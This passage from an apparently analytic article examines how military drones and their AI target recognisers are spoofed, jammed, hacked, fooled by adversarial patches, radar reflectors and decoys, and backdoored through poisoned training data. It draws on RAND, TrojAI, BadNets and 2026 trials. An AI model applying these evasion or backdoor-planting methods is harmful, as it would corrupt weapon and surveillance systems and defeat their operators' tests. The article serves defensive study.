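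The Texas result is solid for drones that rely on civilian GPS, but it provides little evidence about weapons that use the encrypted military signals, which the team didn't attack.

### What happened to the RQ-170

Iran's most famous claim concerns one of those better-protected aircraft. In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone that the CIA was flying, with only minor damage to the undercarriage. An anonymous Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS coordinates until it landed in Iran. "The GPS navigation is the weakest point," he said, as quoted by The Diplomat (2011).

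An American official told Fox News that the story was "ludicrous", and the US military blamed a malfunction, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*. Several outside experts were also doubtful, saying in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles and probably many more.

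The main objection to the claim that Iran captured an RQ-170 drone by spoofing its GPS is that the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable, but say spoofing might have worked if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civilian GPS whenever it lost the military signals. Iran could then have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones. Nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 was programmed this way.

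Iran undoubtedly obtained the drone, but the case can't count as a proven hijacking because Iran's account of the capture rests on one anonymous engineer. The American explanation isn't much better documented. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* reports that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how the drone came down intact. Both governments also had an obvious interest in their own version.

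### Jamming and spoofing in Ukraine

Nobody has published a reliable total of drones lost to jamming in Ukraine. The Ukrainian authorities won't say how often electronic warfare, rather than a fault in flight, brings down Russian drones and missiles, and Mint notes that it can be hard to tell the two apart. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that jamming stops 70 to 95 per cent of the radio-controlled drones detected in his team's sector. His figure leaves out undetected drones and those that don't use radio.

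Qubit's Hungarian article *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében* also reports that Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones hit their targets 40 to 60 per cent of the time in good conditions in 2023, but less than 20 to 30 per cent in heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024. Some pilots lost their video feed when the drone was a few hundred metres from the target.

Jamming has also made satellite-guided weapons less accurate. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, from 70 to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, a figure it attributes to interviews. Ukrainian military data show that successful hits by GMLRS, a guided rocket, fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to about 30 per cent in 2023–2024 and often about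 8 per cent in 2025. Those data come from a study by the British institute RUSI, summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming played a large part in this decline, but so did better Russian air defences and the difficulty of getting accurate target coordinates.

Russia has made its weapons harder to jam. Many now carry antennas with several elements, which can detect the direction of a jamming signal and suppress it. Mint says the number of elements grew from four to eight, then 16, then 32, each time in response to an update of Lima, a Ukrainian jamming system. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, such antennas have made ordinary jamming of satellite navigation largely ineffective, which pushes Ukraine towards spoofing.

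Night Watch, the unit that operates Lima, says its false signals sent two ballistic missiles into the Dnipro River in 2026. Around that time, many phones in Kyiv gave their location as Peru. This is good evidence that somebody was transmitting false navigation signals, but not that the signals diverted the missiles. Russian units seem to rely more on jamming. Schwennesen found them far more effective at drowning out small drones' control signals than at systematic spoofing.

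Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, reported in May that Lithuania had accused Russia of steering Ukrainian drones onto NATO territory. This is a government's allegation against an adversary, but if true, it would be a much larger version of the worked example.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, says Russian operators flew jet-powered Shahed attack drones into Kyiv by remote control, over a network in which the radios relay one another's signals. Ukraine used antennas and equipment at hundreds of sites to break those links, which Beskrestnov says forced Russia to pause and upgrade its drones (Interfax-Ukraine's *Flash reveals details of special operation to protect Kyiv*). But he also says Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be, and that electronic warfare can neither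 shoot them down nor redirect them (Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

### Taking over a drone in flight

In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" says of a drone, "We give it false commands while pretending to be the original operator." For a time, his unit exploited a command that told a drone to reconnect to its operator. The drone disconnected from its original controller, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

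His unit can also steer some drones without sending them commands. When jamming starts, certain models turn back to the last place where they had a good signal, and they fly on when it stops. By switching the jamming on and off, the unit keeps such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

The only evidence for either method is one officer's account, and he doesn't say how often they work. The unit can stop a drone from reaching its target, but it doesn't fly the drone home or send it against the Russians. A Russian software update can end even this limited control overnight.

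### Attacks on the software behind the drones

An attacker can disrupt far more drones through the servers that supply their software. In July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into the servers that distributed "1001", Russian firmware that adapts consumer drones for war. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that they displayed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system. The firmware removes the manufacturer's limits on height and distance and lets a drone fly without GPS to avoid spoofing, according to Tufts University. By March 2025 it was on almost 200,000 Russian drones (SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*).

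The developers admitted the break-in but said nobody had altered the firmware itself. They called the risk of malicious code "extremely low", yet advised operators to disconnect their terminals. The disruption is well established because the victims reported it, but nobody has independently confirmed the developers' claim about the firmware.

Two other reports are weaker. Later that month, hackers claimed to have crippled Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker, and to have held up thousands of drones. Gaskar acknowledged only an attempted attack and said its factories were still running, and The Record couldn't verify the hackers' claims. Euromaidan Press, relaying a 2025 Forbes story, described Ukrainian drones carrying malware that could damage a captor's equipment or reveal the captor's location, but the evidence was a video on social media.

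### Cables and on-board guidance

Many crews have replaced the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds the cable as it flies, and commands and video pass along it. The link has no radio signal that an enemy could jam, imitate or detect from a distance. Kostiuk and colleagues put the usual range of Russian models at 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 50 or even 65.

Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that drones controlled by cable made up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The National Guard isn't typical of Ukraine's forces, since The Kyiv Independent reports that the country as a whole relies on cable far less than Russia does. The Atlantic Council says Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and China's army are reportedly adopting the technology too.

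The fibre-optic cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control. It can also lead an enemy to the operator. Qubit reports that Ukrainian units several times followed a fibre back to a Russian drone base and destroyed the base with rockets. According to The Kyiv Independent, a 50-kilometre spool that used to cost about $300 now costs about $2,500, while a radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. The cable protects only the link, so a drone that also depends on satellite navigation still needs a defence against spoofing.

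The other solution is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. In most of these weapons, the pilot still chooses the target, then hands over control for the last few hundred metres, where jamming and terrain most often break the link. Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish basic software, which follows a patch of contrast in the picture and needs no training, from more advanced software, which uses a trained recogniser to tell types of object apart.

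Some Geran drones, the Russian-made version of the Shahed, now have such a target lock. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's military intelligence has also found a navigation system called Susanin on a recent Geran-4. Susanin compares the ground below with stored images, so the drone can hold its course without satellites. Both sides are still some way from doing this reliably over long distances, according to a manager at the German drone maker Quantum Systems, quoted by Mint.

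Jamming the control link has little effect on a drone that steers by its own camera. An attacker has to interfere with the camera's view or with the software that processes its images.

### Deceiving cameras, lidar and radar directly

Radar deception has the longest history in combat. In 1943 British bombers dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Modern jammers can record a radar's pulse and send back an altered copy, which makes an aircraft appear to be at the wrong distance or speed. Armed forces also buy pods that imitate the signatures of the ships and planes that tow them and draw missiles away, according to Mint. It's harder to plant a convincing object in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image, because the false echoes have to stay consistent as the sensor moves.

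A strong enough light can dazzle a camera. This is closer to jamming than to spoofing because the picture disappears. Some military aircraft carry lasers that go further and confuse the heat-seeking sensors of incoming missiles. Patterns and decoys leave the sensor working normally but fool the recognition software.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Researchers have made the lidars of self-driving cars report nonexistent objects and miss real ones, mostly in laboratories and controlled outdoor tests. There seems to be no confirmed public case of such an attack on a weapon in combat, and lidar is still uncommon on the cheap drones that do most of the fighting in Ukraine.

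## Can the recogniser be fooled by what it is shown?

An evasion attack changes what the sensor records so that an intact recogniser gives the wrong answer. Researchers have fooled recognisers by altering stored images for more than a decade. Printed patterns on real vehicles work much less reliably, and the published attacks on radar recognisers have been carried out only in software.

### Why a small change can alter the label

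Training adjusts the numbers inside a recogniser until it makes few errors on labelled images. An attacker leaves those numbers alone and adjusts the image until the error grows. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, set out the usual form of the problem for radar images. The attacker searches for the change δ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

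- x is the original image and y is its correct label.
- f is the recogniser and θ stands for the numbers it learned in training.
- δ is the attacker's change to the image, with one value for each pixel.
- L is the loss, which measures how far the recogniser's output is from the correct label.
- ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel, and keeping it small keeps the change hard to see.

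An attacker can use calculus, rather than trial and error, to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, the same calculation that training uses to lower it. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and can repeat the step several times.

The carrier beside the barn, from the example at the start, filled a patch of 35 by 15 pixels, or 525 pixels. The recogniser scored it 0.72 for "armoured carrier" and 0.19 for "tractor". Models usually compute such scores from raw numbers, and here the raw number for "armoured carrier" would be about 1.33 higher than the one for "tractor". Suppose that changing one pixel by a single step of brightness, too little for a person to notice, changes this gap by 0.005. If every pixel is made one step brighter or darker at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the gap typically changes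 by about 0.11 (0.005 × √525). If every change is chosen to favour "tractor", the gap shifts by 2.6 (0.005 × 525), which puts "tractor" ahead by about 1.3. Real recognisers don't respond so evenly, but the example shows why a calculated change can affect the result far more than random noise of the same strength.

To alter stored pixels, an attacker must already be inside the computer system. A soldier who wants to hide a vehicle can only change the scene. Hence the adversarial patch, which covers a small area but can use strong colours within it. The attacker can't choose the height, angle or light from which a drone will view the patch, so the calculation has to cover many possibilities. It maximises the average of

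L(f(A(δ, x, t)), y)

over many images x and many variations t in angle, size and brightness. A is the operation that places the patch δ in the image.

This averaging makes the attack much weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect on 24 simulated overhead views of vehicles, using a model that labels every pixel. When they computed a separate pattern for each view, the attack succeeded every time, and the model failed to recognise 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded in 58 per cent of cases, and in 42 per cent once it also had to be printable. Pictures in which a tiny patch hides a vehicle from a model often come from the easier case, where the attacker already has the exact frame.

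### What an attacker needs to know

An attacker who can't obtain the enemy's recogniser can train a stand-in on similar pictures and compute the attack against that. This often works because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on the same cues, including poor ones. Zhang, Qin and colleagues found that a radar recogniser relied more on the ground around a vehicle than on the vehicle itself. Two models that both relied on the ground in this way would share a weakness.

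*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, is the fullest military study of the question. The American research institute RAND published it in 2022. In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted signals while the enemy tries to hide it. The study excludes decoys, and it also excludes attackers who have broken into the network, since they could do worse things than alter pixels.

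In the first experiment, the team trained a simple recogniser on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. They then attacked it digitally, using five different levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker has | The recogniser's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| The complete model (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
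| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Guessing among ten equally common objects would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the black-box attack left the recogniser little better than chance. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the recogniser's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent.

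Secrecy therefore gave the defender an advantage of about ten percentage points. RAND still recommends protecting the model and its training data, reasoning that each piece of information the attacker lacks makes the attack harder. The advantage may well be greater in practice. CIFAR-10's pictures are very alike, which probably made the stand-in unusually similar to its target, and the attacker could change every pixel. An army that has to collect its own pictures of the enemy's targets, from the enemy's viewpoint, would struggle to build as good a copy.

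The team also tested two defences. One split the training data among three models, with one deployed and the others held in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. Each model was weaker because it learned from only a third of the data. Under the black-box attack, these models scored 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The defence makes sense only for an owner who expects theft and has plenty of training data.

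The other defence scrambled the pixels of each picture before the recogniser saw it, in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but the recogniser's accuracy fell by 20 per cent even without an attack, because such models depend on patterns among neighbouring pixels. That is a serious drawback for a weapon that already misses many targets, since the loss is constant and an attack may never happen.

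### The Jeep and the drone

Next the team tested the attack outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a remote property with thick foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They put patches on the Jeep in some runs and on the ground along its route in others. They then ran three detectors on the video, and the attacker had complete knowledge of each one.

In the preliminary digital test, patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three. The printed patches were less effective. At around 100 feet, they stopped detectors from drawing a correct box around the Jeep, which was detected as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. Even the successes were partial, because a weapon that detects one Jeep as two objects still has something to aim at.

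The detectors were poorly suited to the task even before patches were added. None had a category for Jeeps, two had been trained on satellite images of towns, and one of those two often labelled the Jeep a building. Without patches, all three still located the Jeep in most frames.

RAND concludes that at the distances from which surveillance aircraft work, an effective pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large to put on anything that moves. This holds only for the same camera. The pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, and a longer lens increases that number at any height. A small attack drone also has to fly right up to its target, where a much smaller pattern would cover as many pixels. The Jeep test is therefore more reassuring for an aircraft that watches from miles away than for a munition on its final approach.

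RAND proposes enlarging and shrinking each image and running separate models at several scales, since a patch is unlikely to work at all of them. If the models disagree, a person can look at the image. This takes an analyst's time and more computing power, which is scarce on a small drone. The less demanding alternative is to use one model that recognises targets when they are still very small in the picture, before the camera can make out a patch.

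### One failure every 3.3 seconds

Even an excellent patch would sometimes fail. RAND gives the example of a patch that works in 99 per cent of frames in a video running at 30 frames a second. The detector would then find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average (30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second). RAND judges this enough for well-designed software to keep track of the vehicle.

According to a note, the calculation treats errors as uncorrelated, so every frame gives the detector a new one-in-a-hundred chance. This is hard to defend, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same view, and a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the same pattern succeeded in 69 per cent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up and in 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell from 29 per cent almost directly overhead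 to zero at shallow angles. A drone's height and angle change over seconds, so the failures will come in bursts.

Suppose the patch fails at random about once every five minutes, for three seconds each time. It still works in 99 per cent of frames. The table gives the chance that the detector finds the vehicle at least once.

| Time in view | Every frame independent | Three-second bursts |
|---|---|---|
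| 10 seconds | 95% | 4% |
| 1 minute | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| 10 minutes | Over 99.9% | 87% |

Bursts of detections also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because many trackers ignore isolated detections to suppress false positives. A vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so among other traffic it would be hard to tell whether two detections that far apart are of the same vehicle. A three-second burst gives the tracker 90 detections in a row, which is more than enough.

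RAND's conclusion therefore holds for a surveillance drone that circles for half an hour, but the calculation is a poor guide for a munition that has ten seconds to find its target. The 99 per cent figure is also generous to the attacker, because Shrestha and colleagues achieved much less with a printable pattern, even at the closest range they simulated.

### Field trials in 2026

Printed patches have since worked at heights above RAND's 100 feet (30 metres). In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put them on three real cars and filmed one set of scenes from about 40 metres up, the height of a ten-storey building, and another from a drone at about 60 metres. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, an older public model called YOLOv3 that had been retrained on overhead pictures of cars.

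On the street, patches on the roof reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. Results in the car park varied more, at 21 per cent for a run in shade and 51 and 75 per cent for two runs in sunlight. Lighting conditions also last much longer than a frame.

These ratios don't show how often the detector lost a car, because that depends on the threshold. The carrier by the barn had an average score of 0.70. At 34 per cent of that, its score would be 0.24, and the software would discard the detection at any threshold in the earlier table. At 75 per cent, its score would be 0.52, enough to pass a threshold of 0.40.

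The trial also showed how misleading digital tests can be. In those tests, strips around the car lowered the detector's confidence more than a patch on the roof did. Outdoors, the strips were less effective than the roof patches, and in one run they lowered confidence only to 75 per cent of normal.

Woo and Lee attribute the patch's effect mainly to its computed pattern rather than to its covering part of the car. Their confidence figures support this, since a computed patch on the roof cut confidence by 73 per cent in the digital test and a random one by 29 per cent. Their average-precision figures suggest the opposite. The detector scored 56 per cent on clean images, 20 per cent with a random patch on the roof and 6 per cent with a computed one, so random colours accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost.

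Shrestha and colleagues compared each patch with another object of the same size to separate the effect of the patch's computed pattern from the effect of placing any object there. For models that draw boxes around vehicles, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from the presence of any such object, and the pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable, and in the worst case the pattern added about 60 percentage points.

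The same researchers also printed their decals, photographed them from the air and detected no effect. But the trial could rule out only success rates above 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the decals may have worked as well as predicted.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to, because their methods differed. Woo and Lee attacked a model they knew completely and measured any loss of confidence, even if the detector still reported the car. Shrestha and colleagues counted a success only when the model failed to detect the vehicle, and they used a more restricted set of colours. Woo and Lee found, as RAND did, that a digital result can be a poor predictor of a physical one. The decal trial can't settle whether that is so, because its result is compatible with the simulation.

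All three outdoor tests used ordinary cameras. A thermal camera registers heat instead of colour, so a printed pattern would probably show up as a plain sheet. The tests therefore don't show whether an attacker could build a patch that works against the heat-seeking sensors on many weapons.

### Radar attacks exist only in simulation

Synthetic aperture radar doesn't register colour either, so an attacker has to change the echoes. The usual tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles and bounce a radar pulse back the way it came. It appears in the image as a bright spot. Reflectors are cheap and portable, and, unlike a printed pattern, they don't have to be large to show up from far away.

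RAND tested radar reflectors in simulation. The team took images from MSTAR, a public American set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and pasted them into larger radar scenes. Their detector had a mean average precision of 57 per cent. This fell to 32 per cent when they added simulated reflectors to the vehicles, but reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56 per cent.

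They also point out that reflectors are easy to detect. Simple software without any AI can find a bright spot in a radar image, and whoever runs it can then send a camera to look. A more sophisticated enemy could transmit false echoes, but these might fool human analysts as well as the recogniser, so there would be little reason to aim at the recogniser alone. RAND concludes that adding recognition software to radar doesn't create a weakness that anyone would exploit in practice.

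The retraining result shows that a detector can learn to cope with reflectors of the kind it has trained on, but the owner has to know that the enemy is using them. RAND estimates that a fix takes days to weeks once somebody has noticed the attack, while noticing it depends on luck and on how often people check. An enemy could also change the arrangement of the reflectors after each update.

Newer work suggests that learned recognisers have a weakness of their own. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated how radar pulses bounce off reflectors and added the result to real MSTAR images. Unlike earlier studies, theirs didn't assume that the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will look. With four reflectors in computed positions, a recogniser that normally scored 99.6 per cent mislabelled 69.1 per cent of the images it had previously got right. Four reflectors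 in random positions, also arranged to cover every direction, fooled it only 7.4 per cent of the time, so the bright spots that reflectors add to an image can't explain the result on their own.

The attack's success on other models varied. It fooled one of them 76.9 per cent of the time, more often than it fooled the model for which the researchers had computed the positions. Attacks computed on other models were much less effective when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest recogniser to fool throughout.

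MSTAR makes such attacks look easier than they would be in the field. All its images of a given vehicle type show one physical scene from different directions. The attack was therefore tested on a vehicle in the same setting used to compute it, so the result doesn't show that the same arrangement would hide a different tank somewhere else. Recognition is also easier in MSTAR than in war, because every image is a close crop with the vehicle roughly in the middle.

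Two digital studies from Fudan University in China also report large effects. In one, *SRAW-Attack*, the researchers warped radar images slightly, mostly in the background, and fooled eight recognisers in 78.6 per cent of cases on average. The rate was still 63 per cent against a recogniser trained to resist such attacks. The researchers had full knowledge of each model, and they call a physical version of the attack "challenging".

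Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a radar ship detector by weakening the echo from part of each ship. On 100 test images, average precision fell from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent. The share of ships missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and false detections rose from about one in every 23 images to about one per image. They suggest that a jammer could produce the same change in the real signal, but they haven't built one. It would have to match its transmissions to the radar's pulses closely enough to darken a chosen part of the image.

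Lemeire and colleagues state that no study has yet tested such an attack end to end with an airborne radar. RAND may have been too quick to say that AI adds no weakness, but its doubts about whether anyone can exploit such a weakness still stand.

### Can a second sensor settle the matter?

A printed patch doesn't fool a radar, and a reflector does little to a camera, so RAND regards combining several sensors as one of the strongest defences. The team didn't test this defence against an attack, but they did look at an accident in which a vehicle with several sensors failed without any attacker.

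In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path.

A majority vote might not have saved her, because an object that is unusual for one sensor can be unusual for the others too. RAND recommends that software keep tracking an object even when its label changes, and match new detections to objects already on record. In a weapon, a patch that changed the label from "carrier" to "tractor" for two seconds would then not erase the carrier's track. This wouldn't help if the patch worked from the first frame, since there would be no carrier track to keep.

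### Has anyone done this in war?

DARPA says in an undated description of its red-team programme, *SABER*, that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It adds that researchers usually test them under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

For computed patterns, the public record up to October 2026 still supports this. Woo and Lee's trial comes closest, but they controlled the cars, knew the detector and chose the camera position. In war, the enemy chooses the recogniser, the height, the angle and the time of day. An army that had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret, because an enemy who learned of the pattern could retrain the recogniser. DARPA concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown", so they could still be serious.

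### Decoys, paint and tyres

Armies deceived observers long before automatic recognisers existed, and the old methods require no knowledge of the enemy's model. RAND concludes that such methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than computed attacks.

RAND's clearest evidence comes from audio tests. The team tried to fool software that identified speakers in Chinese recordings, as an army might do with intercepted radio. The software was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings and 70 per cent after a sophisticated computed attack. Adding ordinary static cut its accuracy to 56 per cent and lowering the sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent, though reducing the volume cut it only to 75 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the computed attack, which was designed for use against software that transcribes speech. Still, the crude methods would also work over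 a real radio link, whereas the computed attack failed over one in RAND's tests.

Pictures give a similar result. A printable computed pattern fooled one of the models that Shrestha and colleagues tested in 12.7 per cent of cases. A plain grey square of the same size did so in 8.2 per cent, about two-thirds as often.

The best-known attempt in a real war is Russia's use of car tyres, which satellite photographs in 2023 showed laid across the wings and bodies of its bombers. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect against explosives carried by drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. This is plausible, since the tyres break up the outline and cover part of the surface, much as a random patch does on a car roof. But there seems to be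 no published test comparing the same bomber with and without tyres.

Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid doesn't show whether tyres laid on bombers would have confused a weapon that relied on its recogniser alone. The drones hit bombers with tyres on them, but people steered the drones by live video for at least part of the flight, and a person can recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres.

Ordinary concealment works better than a patch designed to fool the recogniser when the attacker doesn't know the model or can't predict the viewing distance. A cover or net hides the features that any recogniser needs, and breaking up an object's outline still has an effect when the image is too coarse to show a fine pattern. Concealment also works on people, whereas a brightly coloured patch may catch an analyst's eye.

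A computed pattern makes more sense on a vehicle that has to keep moving and can't stay under a net. It would be most effective against a drone that runs a publicly available detector, approaches to within a few dozen metres and chooses its target without a person. The Swedish demonstration drone ran a public detector and chose its target without a person, although its makers may have retrained the detector enough to defeat an attack computed on the public version.

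Decoys create false positives instead of hiding anything. In the first section's invented week of surveillance, a drone with a threshold of 0.80 reported 28 of the 50 carriers and two other objects, so 93 per cent of its reports were right. If the enemy adds 50 dummy carriers that score the same as real ones, the software reports 28 of those too, and the share of correct reports drops to 48 per cent. Raising the threshold further doesn't help, since it removes real carriers and good dummies at the same rate.

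Such a dummy can also have a real carrier's shape, metal surfaces and warm engine, and so deceive a camera, a radar and a thermal sensor together, which no published patch does. If the weapon chooses its own target, it wastes half its strikes. If analysts review each report, RAND expects a flood of false reports to take up their time until they start to ignore the software.

Each decoy that someone identifies gives the recogniser's owner a new training example, and the next version may be able to tell it from a real vehicle. A vehicle hidden by a patch provides no example, because the owner doesn't know it was there.

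## Can the recogniser be corrupted before the weapon is used?

Researchers have repeatedly planted hidden faults in recognition software by tampering with its training, and the altered software still passed its ordinary tests. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a fault in a military recogniser. Planting one requires access to one of the many people, companies or computers that handle the recogniser before the weapon is used, whereas a patch or decoy only has to be placed in the camera's view.

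### From the first picture to the latest update

The table lists the usual stages in developing a recogniser. Armies seldom publish who does the work for them at each stage, so the middle column lists likely candidates.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures | Drone crews, sellers of satellite images, anyone in the scene | Which pictures exist and what they show |
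| Labelling | Contractors and their staff | The "correct" answers the recogniser learns |
| Borrowing a base model | Its developers; the website that hosts it | The model itself, before the army receives it |
| Training | Engineers, cloud companies, authors of software packages | The data, the training code or the result |
| Packaging | Engineers who shrink the model to fit a small computer | The file, possibly after its tests |
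| On-board computer | Chip designer, factory, board maker, distributor, repair staff | The chip, its built-in software or the stored model |
| Updates | Whoever runs the update server; devices that help to retrain the model | The model on every weapon that accepts the update |

A labeller can corrupt the recogniser without any computing skill. If he marks one carrier in five as a tractor, the finished recogniser will probably miss more carriers, and a test on correctly labelled pictures will reveal the problem. But if the labeller's firm also labelled the test pictures, they may contain the same mistakes, in which case the recogniser will score well by repeating them.

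Few teams train a recogniser from scratch. They usually fine-tune a published base model, which means taking a model that already detects everyday objects and continuing its training on their own pictures. This saves a great deal of time and data, but the team also inherits whatever the base model's developers put into it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In it, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and borrowed models that go into modern AI.

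Engineers usually round a model's numbers or remove some of them to fit it onto a drone's computer, so the packaged file differs from the original throughout, even when nobody has tampered with it. An inspector looking for tampering therefore needs to compare the file with a packaged copy that has itself passed the tests.

### Why a backdoored recogniser passes its tests

Poisoning changes the recogniser's parameters rather than the picture it is given. The finished recogniser may then make mistakes on ordinary pictures, or only on pictures that contain a backdoor's trigger.

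Training normally searches for the numbers θ that make the total loss on the training pictures as small as possible. When some of those pictures are poisoned, the total has two parts:

the sum of L(f(x; θ), y) over the honest pictures + the sum of L(f(x*; θ), y*) over the poisoned ones

As before, f is the recogniser and L measures how far its output is from the label. A clean picture x has the correct label y. A poisoned picture x* contains the trigger and has the label the attacker wants, y*. If the poisoned pictures show carriers with the trigger and the label "tractor", the recogniser can reduce both parts of the total at once by learning to label carriers correctly unless the trigger is present. No clean picture contradicts this rule, because none contains the trigger, and even a small recogniser has millions of adjustable numbers to store it in.

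Suppose engineers test a clean recogniser and a backdoored one on the same 10,000 images, none of which contains the trigger. The attacker, who knows the trigger, runs another test on 1,000 pictures of carriers that contain it. These figures are invented.

| Test | Clean recogniser | Backdoored recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images without the trigger | 9,400 right (94.0%) | 9,394 right (93.9%) |
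| 1,000 carriers with the trigger | 930 right (93%) | 20 right (2%) |

The engineers see only the first row. A difference of six images gives them no reason for suspicion, because a score of 94 per cent typically varies by about 24 images between one sample of 10,000 and another. Precision and recall come from the same images, so they don't expose the backdoor either.

A bigger test set hardly helps engineers find the trigger. If the trigger occurred by accident in one ordinary scene in a million, the chance of it appearing in a set of 10,000 images would be about 1 per cent. With a million images the chance would rise to 63 per cent, but the engineers would then have to spot perhaps one extra error among some 60,000 ordinary ones and recognise it as a sign of tampering.

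Poisoning without a trigger is easier to catch. An attacker who only wants to make the recogniser worse has to lower its score on ordinary pictures, which an accuracy test measures. The attacker can still succeed if the owner has no better recogniser to compare it with, or blames the poor score on difficult pictures.

### From road signs to the TrojAI programme

The standard early demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), from New York University. It addresses the risk to users who download a ready-made model or pay someone else to train one. The researchers put a backdoor into a recogniser of handwritten digits, then into one for American road signs. The second recogniser labelled stop signs correctly unless they carried a particular sticker, in which case it labelled them speed-limit signs. It performed as well on the user's own test pictures as a model without the backdoor.

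The researchers then retrained the road-sign model for a different task. The backdoor partly survived: accuracy fell by 25 per cent on average when the trigger was present, a weaker effect than in the original model. This is the most important result for an army using a borrowed base model, because fine-tuning on military pictures may not remove a backdoor planted earlier. The researchers controlled all of the original training, so the experiment represents a dishonest supplier better than an outsider who slips a few pictures into a dataset.

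A weapon usually has to locate objects as well as label them, so an attacker can cause more kinds of error. Chan and colleagues showed in *BadDet* (2022) that a detector trained on poisoned pictures can report objects that aren't there, overlook real ones or mislabel them, and that a single trigger can change the label of every object in the picture. An attacker could decide when a weapon made these errors by showing it the trigger. But the trigger has to appear clearly enough in the image, so distance, angle and light limit it much as they limit a printed patch. An attacker who can choose the trigger before training has an advantage over one who must compute a patch for a finished model, because the poisoned pictures can train the recogniser to respond to the trigger under many conditions.

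IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 to find out whether anyone could detect such backdoors in a finished model. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see the training data. Government laboratories produced models with and without hidden triggers, and competing research teams tried to tell them apart on test data the organisers had kept back. The models included image classifiers, object detectors and language models. Some of the backdoors came from direct changes to a model's weights or design rather than from poisoned training data.

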